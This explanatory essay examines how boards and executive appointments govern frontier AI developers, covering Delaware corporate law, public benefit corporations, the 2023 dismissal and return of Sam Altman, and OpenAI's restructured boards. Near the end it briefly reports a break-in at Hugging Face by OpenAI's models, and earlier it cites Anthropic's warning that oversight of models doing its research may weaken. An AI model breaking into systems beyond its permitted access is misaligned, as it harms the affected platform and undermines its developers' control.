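# Boards and executive hiring at frontier AI developers as means of governance

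## What does a board do at a company that builds advanced AI?

A board of directors is legally responsible for overseeing a company. It hires the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the company's largest decisions. At a frontier AI developer, a company that trains some of the most capable AI models in existence, directors and senior executives also decide how fast those models are built and how much testing comes first. Since 2023 these developers have recruited directors and executives from large consumer internet companies, the security field and government. Some people regard such appointments as a means of governing AI. Whether they work as one depends on fairly ordinary company law, particularly on what directors may decide and who can remove them.

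The main American developers differ considerably in who controls them. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. At Anthropic, a body of trustees with no equity in the company elects most of the board. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. At Meta, the founder Mark Zuckerberg holds shares with extra votes. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns the developer xAI. SpaceX went public in June 2026, raising $75 billion, and Anthropic went public that November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

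Boards matter at any company, but the board of an AI developer may oversee technology that the company itself says could be catastrophic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reported that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology it sells. Anthropic added that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A prospectus is imperfect evidence of what executives believe, because companies have a legal motive to list every danger they can think of, since investors who were warned have a weaker case later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, instead criticized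 Anthropic for mentioning existential risk only briefly and playing the danger down "quite a lot".

If the danger is anything like that size, the usual pressure on directors is too weak. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. Any further loss falls on other people, most of whom own no shares and cannot vote for directors.

### What directors decide and what they leave to others

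Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs Anthropic and a large part of American business, puts every corporation's affairs under the management or direction of its board, unless the charter says otherwise. Open Casebook, a law textbook, calls this perhaps the most important provision in the statute and notes that every other state has an equivalent. Delaware's own guide to the law lists long-term plans, strategy, and the hiring and firing of executive officers among the board's decisions. Shareholders own the company, elect the directors, and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger. Executives do nearly everything else. At an AI developer, that ordinarily includes choosing which model to train and when to release it, unless the directors have reserved those decisions for themselves.

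Directors act as a group. By default, a quorum is more than half of the seats, and a majority of the directors present decides. On a board of six, four directors can hold a valid meeting, and three of those four can bind the company. Where the bylaws leave the choice of officers to the board, those three votes are enough to remove a chief executive. To act without a meeting, directors need the written consent of every member. A charter can change much of this, and can give some directors more votes than others.

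Boards delegate some of their work to committees, which may consist of a single director. A committee can exercise almost all of the board's powers if a board resolution or the bylaws grant them, but it cannot amend the bylaws, or approve or recommend most matters that require a shareholder vote. One safety committee may therefore have authority to stop a product, while another with the same name may only read reports and offer advice. On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the final say on model releases.

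The law also lets directors rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, and on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Boards could not function without this reliance, but it means directors mostly know what executives tell them. At an AI developer, executives may have trouble knowing what is happening themselves, because they may rely on models for their information. Nolan reported Anthropic's warning that its models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so the company could lose track of parts of its own operations. Anthropic also says its ability to measure whether its models are aligned, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developers intended, "may decline".

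### Care, loyalty and independence

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty to the organisation they serve. The duty of care concerns how directors reach a decision. Under Delaware law, directors should obtain the information material to a decision and read it critically. Courts intervene only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do, and even then a company's charter may exempt directors from paying damages.

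The duty of loyalty bars directors from using their seats for private gain or leading the company to break the law for profit. It also requires them to make a good-faith effort to put compliance policies in place and monitor whether senior managers follow them. A company's charter cannot waive damages for breaches of this duty.

Under Delaware's business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turned out badly, if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and they acted with due care and in good faith. The rule would usually protect directors who hold back a profitable model for six months of testing because they fear that an accident would ruin the company, as well as directors who read the same test results and release the model the next day. Fiduciary law therefore settles very little about how cautious an AI developer should be, and leaves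 most of that decision to whoever sits on the board.

An independent director does not work for the company and has no material business tie to it, as defined by whichever rule applies. Stock exchanges set general criteria for independence. Delaware's statute also has a narrower concept, the "disinterested" director, which applies to one transaction at a time. A director is not disinterested if they are a party to the deal, stand to gain from it personally, or have a relationship with an interested person close enough to impair their objective judgement.

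At listed companies, if the board determines that a director meets the exchange's independence criteria, Delaware law presumes that the director is disinterested in any deal to which that director is not a party. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise. If a controlling shareholder is involved, the board must also check for ties to that shareholder. Nomination by an interested person does not by itself count as evidence against a director. A founder can therefore pick every outside member of a board, and all of them can be legally independent if they have no other material tie to the founder or the company. Legal independence also does not show whether a director understands AI or would ever vote against the chief executive.

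### Three legal forms

In an ordinary corporation, the directors work for the shareholders' financial benefit. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that they may consider the interests of other groups only so far as doing so advances that benefit. A director can nearly always justify trying to prevent a disaster by arguing that the disaster would hurt the share price, but can't justify a delay while admitting that it will cost shareholders money and help only outsiders.

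A nonprofit has no shareholders with a claim on its profits, and its directors serve the purpose in its charter. Delaware applies its usual board rules to nonprofit corporations by default, with members in place of shareholders, though the charter may set different rules. In many nonprofits, the directors choose their own successors.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its sale of shares, gives the company's public benefit as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity. Delaware created this type of company in 2013, and the law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are publicly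 traded or plan to be.

The balancing duty gives directors wide discretion. Under the PBC chapter of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, directors satisfy it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to the members of the public who are supposed to benefit. The company must report on its progress to shareholders at least once every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Leaving the form has also become easier. Cooley notes that in 2020 Delaware stopped requiring a supermajority of shareholders to approve a company's conversion into or out of a PBC.

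The first Delaware ruling on the duties of PBC directors came on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. A private PBC short of capital had borrowed from two existing investors on terms that would lift their holding from about 25% of the company to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the committee of directors that had negotiated the deal. Directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors cannot have that as their only aim, and dismissed the claims. The plaintiffs had mainly attacked the financial side of the process, and had not challenged how the committee balanced all the interests. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, expect the ruling to give PBC boards significant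 protection and flexibility. They are partners at Wilson Sonsini, a firm that appears on Anthropic's registration document, but the text of the statute supports their reading. A PBC board may put safety ahead of profit, but it has much the same legal protection if it gives profit more weight.

### Shares, votes and control

A share usually combines a claim on the company's value with a vote to elect directors. A company can separate the two by issuing different classes of shares. A supervoting share has more votes than its economic value would give it.

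Take an invented company with 100 shares of equal value. The founder owns 15 of them, with ten votes each, and outside investors own the other 85, with one vote each. The founder has 150 votes and the investors have 85, which makes 235 in all. The founder's part is 150/235, or about 64% of the votes, for 15% of the company's value. The investors do not get a third of the board for their third of the votes. Under the usual rules every share votes on every seat, so the founder wins each seat by 150 to 85 and elects every director. The founder can also remove any of them without giving a reason. (If the directors serve staggered terms, the default rule is that shareholders need a cause.)

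The founder can sell some of the stake and keep control. Suppose a share drops to one vote when the founder sells it, as is common. The founder still wins 100 votes to 90 with ten shares left, but loses 90 to 91 with nine. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* names Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap as holders of supervoting shares, and describes the arrangement as a common way to protect technology founders from shareholder pressure.

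A charter can also reserve seats for one class of shares. If the invented company created a new class with no economic value and let its holders elect three of five directors, the founder, with 64%, would elect only the other two. The founder also couldn't remove the three without cause, because only the class that elected them can do that. Anthropic's trust holds shares of this kind.

Stock exchanges treat a listed company as a controlled company when one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. A controlled company may opt out of some exchange rules on independence, including the rule that most directors be independent. Anthropic told investors that it is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. Delaware's definition of a controlling stockholder is wider. It includes someone with at least a third of the votes who also has managerial authority and, in effect, the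 power of a majority holder. If the invented founder sold down to nine shares, just under half of the votes, the company would no longer be a controlled company under the exchange's rules, but a founder who was still chief executive might well remain a controlling stockholder in a Delaware court.

### What an appointment can add

A new director or executive can bring a vote, knowledge, or a signal to outsiders, and these are easily confused. On a board of seven, one vote changes the result only when the other six split evenly. An executive without a board seat has no vote but has authority over staff and budgets, which the board can take back. A knowledgeable director can notice that a report on a model's safety has left something out, which may be worth more than a vote if colleagues listen. The signal is what customers, regulators and investors infer from who was appointed. If a retired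 general joined the board of a company whose founder can replace all the directors, the company would gain security expertise and probably some credibility with the defence ministry, but the general's vote would count for little.

This is why who can appoint and remove a director matters as much as the director's background. Two directors might have the same career and the same doubts about a model that the chief executive wants to release, but the founder can dismiss one of them at will, while only trustees with no money in the company can dismiss the other. The first may still object, and a well-known director can badly embarrass a founder by resigning publicly, which limits the founder's power in practice. But the first director, unlike the second, has to expect to be dismissed for voting against the release.

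The law professor Jesse Fried and the doctoral candidate Idan Reiter, both at Harvard, have written about "mission guardians", people with the power to override investors for the sake of a company's purpose. Fortune (2026), reporting on their paper, counted only three companies that had ever installed such guardians in a for-profit structure (the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic). It judged that one of the three had failed spectacularly and another had already broken down once. Three cases are too few to prove that the idea cannot work, but the Ben & Jerry's dispute shows how an owner might get around a guardian. Ben & Jerry's accused its parent, Unilever, of dismissing the ice cream maker's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting its political activism. If the accusation is right, Unilever could remove the person carrying out the mission without having to argue with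 the guardians about it.

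## What did the firing and return of Sam Altman in 2023 show about a board's power?

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the night of 21 November Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's for-profit company, and the for-profit company's investors had no vote on its directors. Few boards have had more legal power over a chief executive, so the reversal is useful evidence of what a board needs besides legal power.

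### Five days in November

The board had six members. Three were co-founders of OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors who held no equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. If all six voted, the independent directors needed Sutskever's vote for a majority.

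On 16 November those four signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). They told Murati that evening and Altman at noon the next day. OpenAI (2023) then published the board's statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. They gave no example. They expected a "seamless transition" under Murati and expected Brockman, whom they had removed as chair, to stay as an employee, but he quit within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people left that day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

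Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had no seat on the board. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the firing from Murati 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, as GeekWire found in court documents released later. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary for Altman's team, Microsoft RAI Inc., which they could register on Monday morning.

On Sunday the directors said they stood by their decision. They replaced Murati, who was already trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. Altman had decided that evening to accept, as he wrote in a message that Microsoft (2023) published two days later.

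More than nine in ten of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Good Morning America reported that nearly all of the 800 employees signed, and that they demanded the board's resignation and Altman's return. Field counted more than 750 signatures. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg story, gave over 700 out of about 770. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, three days after helping to dismiss Altman, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

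The two sides settled on Tuesday. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair of a three-person board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. The new directors were to recruit a larger board and commission an independent review. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman and Microsoft both wanted seats on the larger board. A week later, Altman and Taylor told staff in messages that OpenAI published that Microsoft would get an observer, who could attend board meetings but not vote. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals*, relayed reports that no investor would get a full seat.

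### What came out later

Taylor and Summers oversaw the review and hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI did not publish the firm's report (OODA Loop, 2024), but in March 2024 it released a summary by the committee that had commissioned the report.

WilmerHale found that the board's public statement had described its reasons accurately. The directors had dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work or its finances. They had acted within their broad discretion, but they had moved quickly, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but this does not settle whether the board should have dismissed him, because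 a board can remove a chief executive without being forced to.

Altman had proposed both Taylor and Summers for the board, which is some reason to read the summary with caution. But during the negotiations, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had worried that Summers would decide Altman's future and was "so mercurial". Sutskever later testified that he knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence. The finding that the old board had described its reasons accurately also did not help Altman.

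Much of the remaining evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk lost (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). GeekWire cautions that the exhibits it studied are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. Witnesses also had reputations to protect, and some had money at stake. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI, worth about $5 billion in November 2025 according to Republic World.

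In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several departures. He discussed his concerns with the independent directors, and when they asked for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. RTÉ reported that he testified at trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors. The deposition suggests he was less methodical, having doubts for a year but writing the memo on request.

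Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked her accounts with the other colleagues involved, saying it "didn't occur to me". He had suggested in the memo that the directors speak to certain people, but he did not know whether they had.

In video testimony reported by Newsday, Toner said the board dismissed Altman for "a pattern of behavior", not a single cause. One example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she and McCauley learned about from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Altman replied that the board had been discussing a chat product for months and that this was a "research preview" of existing technology, but acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the directors about the release. At trial he said "I was not trying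 to deceive the board" and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

The testimony seems slightly at odds with WilmerHale's finding about safety. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip OpenAI's internal safety board. Sutskever's memo contained a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, though he later admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. Murati called her concerns "completely management related". These accounts can probably all be true, because the directors could have thought no particular product was dangerous and still worried that they would not find out if one were. A chief executive's candour is therefore partly a safety question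 for a board with a safety mission.

### Why a lawful vote failed

The directors knew little about the company from the inside. Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed". They complained that Altman kept things from them, so their case against him was bound to have gaps, which they filled largely with material from two executives. They also misjudged the staff. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. Talking to more people would have helped, but each conversation would have increased the risk of Altman hearing about the plan. WilmerHale's inquiry took about three months with the company's cooperation, and the old board could hardly have done the same in secret.

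The directors acted in secret and then said very little. Employees had to decide whether to side with Altman, whom they knew, without being able to assess the accusation against him. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors either, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. The directors probably could not have explained themselves fully without exposing Murati and Sutskever as their sources. But they did explain themselves to Murati, who texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons". Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to the decision. By Toner's account, Murati was waiting to see "which way the wind would blow" and did not realize that her own position would sway the outcome.

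Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had promised them equity, much of it unvested, and they were waiting for a planned sale that would let them cash out some of their shares. A collapse would have wiped out most of this. Microsoft estimated that taking on the OpenAI team and matching their pay and unvested equity would cost about $25 billion, an average of more than $30 million for each of 770 people. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) puts the offer that Nadella acknowledged in court at up to $29 billion. Many employees may have been moved instead by trust in Altman or fear for their work, and Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his own equity that weekend. Still, signing the letter required no financial sacrifice, and refusing to sign did nothing to protect an employee's shares.

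Microsoft's offer made the threat to resign credible. Seven hundred people who quit a company usually scatter, and few employers could have given them the computing power to continue training large models. Sutskever testified that funding made "the difference between an ant and a cat", since without it "there is no big computer". Microsoft could offer to hire the whole group, with Altman in charge, and let them use its own data centres. It had also held a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology since 2019. But Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. Nadella testified, according to another GeekWire report, that Microsoft had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI", and he called hiring the team "definitely not my preferred thing". He preferred to keep OpenAI intact with Altman running it. He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, although Altman's texts to Murati describe the two men jointly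 rejecting an arrangement D'Angelo had proposed and preparing a "plan b".

By Monday, the directors still had their votes but were about to lose OpenAI's staff. Nobody had the legal power to remove them, so they could have refused to resign and kept OpenAI's name and existing models. But most of the people able to build the next models would have been working for Microsoft, whose directors answer to shareholders. Executives told the board that without Altman OpenAI would be destroyed, contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. That is defensible as a claim about a nonprofit's purpose, since a charity exists to serve its cause and not to survive. But letting OpenAI be destroyed would have been a weak plan in November 2023, because the same research would probably have continued under a different owner, without the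 nonprofit's oversight.

Sutskever testified that the directors discussed another option over the weekend, a merger in which the rival developer Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, though he did not know which side had proposed it. He opposed the idea, and the other directors were more open to it, but the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles.

### Overreach, duty or poor preparation

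Many people thought the board had overreached. Fortune (2023) noted criticism of a structure that let a nonprofit board remove the chief executive without consulting the largest investors. Jones (2023), in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*, quoted Nadella's complaint that "surprises are bad", and Nadella said at trial that the directors should have contacted him first. It is hard to dispute that this would have been courteous and prudent, but the complaint is much less convincing as a challenge to the board's authority, because the structure existed to keep investors from deciding such questions. If Microsoft had been entitled to advance notice, it could have organized its response before the vote. The better argument for overreach is that four directors put nearly 800 people's jobs at risk on evidence they had barely checked.

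Toner and McCauley's testimony supports a more favourable reading, in which the board did its job but lost to people with more power. In this reading, the directors concluded that they could not supervise Altman and used the one remedy they clearly had. Even WilmerHale, working for their successors, accepted that they had been sincere in their stated reasons and had the right to act. But they had no hold over the staff or the computing power. The weakness in this account is that the coalition against Altman also broke up from within. Sutskever changed sides in three days, and the directors' choice for interim chief executive began working against them almost at once.

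Sutskever blamed poor preparation, testifying that the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. Nadella called the affair "amateur city". The directors gave Murati less than a day's notice and apparently never secured her public support. Toner said Murati would not serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, but the board seems to have expected her to do that. The directors announced the dismissal without giving an example of the conduct they objected to, and went through two interim chief executives in three days.

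Poor preparation is the best documented of these explanations, and it is compatible with the view that the directors had good reason to act. With a successor ready and one or two documented examples of its concerns, the board might have kept enough staff support to stay in place. It might also have failed, since neither would have changed the employees' financial interest or Microsoft's ability to hire them. Murati told the Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without Altman, but she is not a neutral judge, because her own decisions that weekend helped make that true.

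### How the settlement shaped the next board

While negotiating his return, Altman consulted Microsoft about who would oversee him. On 21 November he exchanged texts about possible directors with Nadella, Smith and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. GeekWire later published the names from an unredacted version of the texts. Scott gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". Nadella opposed both Greene and Bing Gordon, an investor and former Amazon director, and testified that he did so because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024.

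Musk's lawyers presented these messages as proof that Microsoft influenced a nonprofit board on which it had no seat. California Insider reported that one of them pressed Altman about having vetted the new board with Nadella's approval as a condition of his return. Nadella answered that Altman had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Both arguments have some merit. Microsoft did not get its way on Summers, whom Smith had called "too risky" and whom Altman accepted with evident reluctance. The old directors kept D'Angelo on the board, kept Altman off it for the time being, and obtained an investigation. But Altman's staff were ready to follow him to Microsoft while the directors bargained with him, and a candidate whom both he and Microsoft strongly opposed had little chance.

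The board also changed the kind of director it looked for. In November 2023 Taylor had promised directors whose experience would range "from technology to safety to policy". The three who joined in March 2024 were Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI emphasized their experience of leading global organizations and dealing with regulators. None of them had made a career in AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the candidates he had suggested for the board came from that field, Nadella said that he did not think safety had been the problem and that the board needed "the right sort of maturity" to make sure OpenAI did not "blow up".

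Appointing directors who had run large organizations was a reasonable response to the failures of November. Such directors would be less likely to dismiss a chief executive without a successor or a communications plan. They would probably also be less willing to dismiss one over a risk that had not yet materialized. The board took some steps to improve its information, setting up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and new committees and tightening its conflict-of-interest policy. It also gave Altman back his seat in March 2024, when the review ended.

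Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board that July. The seat had raised antitrust concerns, and Meyer (2024) welcomed the change in *It’s for the best that Microsoft and Apple won’t be observing OpenAI’s*. Microsoft could no longer observe the board's discussions, but it kept the more valuable approval rights that had come with its investment since 2019. These rights covered major decisions, including changes to OpenAI's structure and any merger or dissolution. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" on the board but that its approval rights covered the conversion of OpenAI's for-profit company into a public benefit corporation.

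## Who sits on OpenAI's two boards, and what do they control?

Until 28 October 2025, a single board governed both OpenAI's nonprofit and its business. On that date, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, with its own board. The Foundation now controls the company mainly by choosing its directors, and so far it has chosen only people who also sit on the Foundation's board.

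### What the Foundation holds

The Foundation's Class N stock gives it control of OpenAI Group, and its ordinary stock gives it a share of the company's value. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between OpenAI and the state's attorney general, the Foundation has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors as long as it keeps the Class N stock. It can also remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval for several major steps, including changing its mission, selling the company or weakening the Class N rights.

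OpenAI Group's charter lets shareholders, as well as the Foundation, remove directors. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the holdings at the time of the restructuring as 26% for the Foundation, about 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for other investors and current and former employees. If each share has one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about 90% of the other shares, which is impossible without Microsoft. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

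Bracy (2026) warned investors in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its ordinary stock and still control the board. The Foundation would still control appointments, but it would lose the votes that help it block a removal. The other shareholders could then reach the two-thirds needed to remove a director without Microsoft's votes.

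The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and Not For Private Gain (2026) valued it at close to $200 billion in September 2026. New share issues can dilute the stake, but Bracy still put it at 26% in July 2026. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Under the old structure, the nonprofit reportedly had only about 2% of the equity, but it was also due all profits above a cap on investors' returns. OpenAI has not published the details of the caps or the number of shares the warrant could bring, so outsiders can't tell whether the Foundation gained or lost when it exchanged its old claim for the stake and warrant.

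*Not For Private Gain* warned that the warrant would give the Foundation a reason to favour speed when the public needed caution. The Foundation's ordinary stock already gives it a similar incentive. If the Foundation stopped a release and OpenAI Group lost a tenth of its value, the Foundation would lose roughly $20 billion.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to leave its nonprofit with charitable work and no control over the business. To do this, it needed to satisfy two state attorneys general who supervise charities, Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it has its headquarters. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes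 review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under pressure from both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. In October the attorneys general agreed not to object, after obtaining 20 concessions by Not For Private Gain's count.

The most important commitment is that when OpenAI Group's directors decide safety and security issues, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This rule is much stricter than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations. The Safety and Security Committee also stays with the Foundation, and its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, is only an observer on OpenAI Group's board.

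OpenAI also agreed to the following terms:

- Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, although its own board decides who qualifies.
- OpenAI Group must have committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, with only independent directors on them.
- OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a weakening of the Class N rights.
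- Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties to each. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer provides this training together with outside lawyers, so an employee of the business helps teach directors to put the mission ahead of private interests.

OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission on "safety and security" issues, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets that phrase. Not For Private Gain regretted that this rule did not explicitly cover lobbying. On most other matters, such as prices, hiring or partnerships, the directors may balance the mission against shareholders' interests, as they would at any public benefit corporation. The Foundation can influence these decisions mainly through its choice of directors.

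California can take disputes over the memorandum to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone. Bracy reported that California's attorney general had confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware had served the company with a subpoena. The Delaware probe followed a break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

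### The directors

The Foundation's board has 11 members, nine of whom also make up OpenAI Group's entire board. The dates below are when each person joined the nonprofit's board, because OpenAI Group's board did not exist before October 2025.

| Director | Background | Joined | Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | November 2023 | Both |
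| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | 2018 | Both |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Returned March 2024 | Both |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 | Both |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | March 2024 | Both |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | June 2024 | Both |
| Zico Kolter | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | August 2024 | Foundation only |
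| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Head of the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners | January 2025 | Both |
| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank | July 2026 | Both |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | July 2026 | Both |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher and US government adviser | September 2026 | Foundation only |

Less is known about the committees. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Christiano joined it when he was appointed. The Foundation also has a Mission and Strategy Committee, whose members must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that OpenAI Group's three required committees existed, and no public record of who sat on them. OpenAI may well have set them up, but outsiders cannot check whether every member is independent.

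The board had seven members after the March 2024 appointments, according to a chart in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024). Two of them have since left. Fidji Simo became an OpenAI executive in 2025, and Larry Summers resigned that November after a congressional committee released his correspondence with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. By June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, and it added three more between July and September.

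### Did the bankers come because of a share listing?

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). It appointed Vélez and Vince about six weeks later, on 21 July. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) called the appointments the clearest sign yet from OpenAI's governance that a listing was coming, possibly in 2027.

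The timing and the two men's careers fit a company that is about to sell shares to the public, which needs directors who can supervise its accounts and answer to large investors. Both men run listed companies, and Vince was previously chief risk officer and treasurer of Goldman Sachs. Before July, OpenAI Group had only six non-employee directors and needed independent directors for three committees.

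OpenAI gave other reasons for appointing Vélez and Vince. The OpenAI Foundation said they had led global institutions through technological change and were strongly committed to philanthropy. Taylor said their experience would help as OpenAI "serves more businesses and people around the world". The announcement did not mention a listing, but this proves little, because US securities law restricts what a company may say publicly about a share sale it has filed for.

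Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI appoints fintech chiefs to governance boards*, suggested that bankers have another advantage because they are used to risk controls and dealing with regulators. AI companies increasingly need both skills. OpenAI probably wanted the two directors both for this experience and to help it prepare for a listing.

The listing is a weaker explanation for the earlier appointments. Taylor had helped lead a listed company, and Simo was running one when she joined in March 2024, more than two years before the filing. The board was then recovering from its failure to remove Altman and wanted people who had managed large organizations. When Ogunlesi joined in January 2025, OpenAI emphasized his knowledge of corporate finance and infrastructure investment. That same month, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. OpenAI would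 have needed help financing these whether or not it planned to list. Summers, an economist, left the board for reasons unrelated to the listing or to financing data centres.

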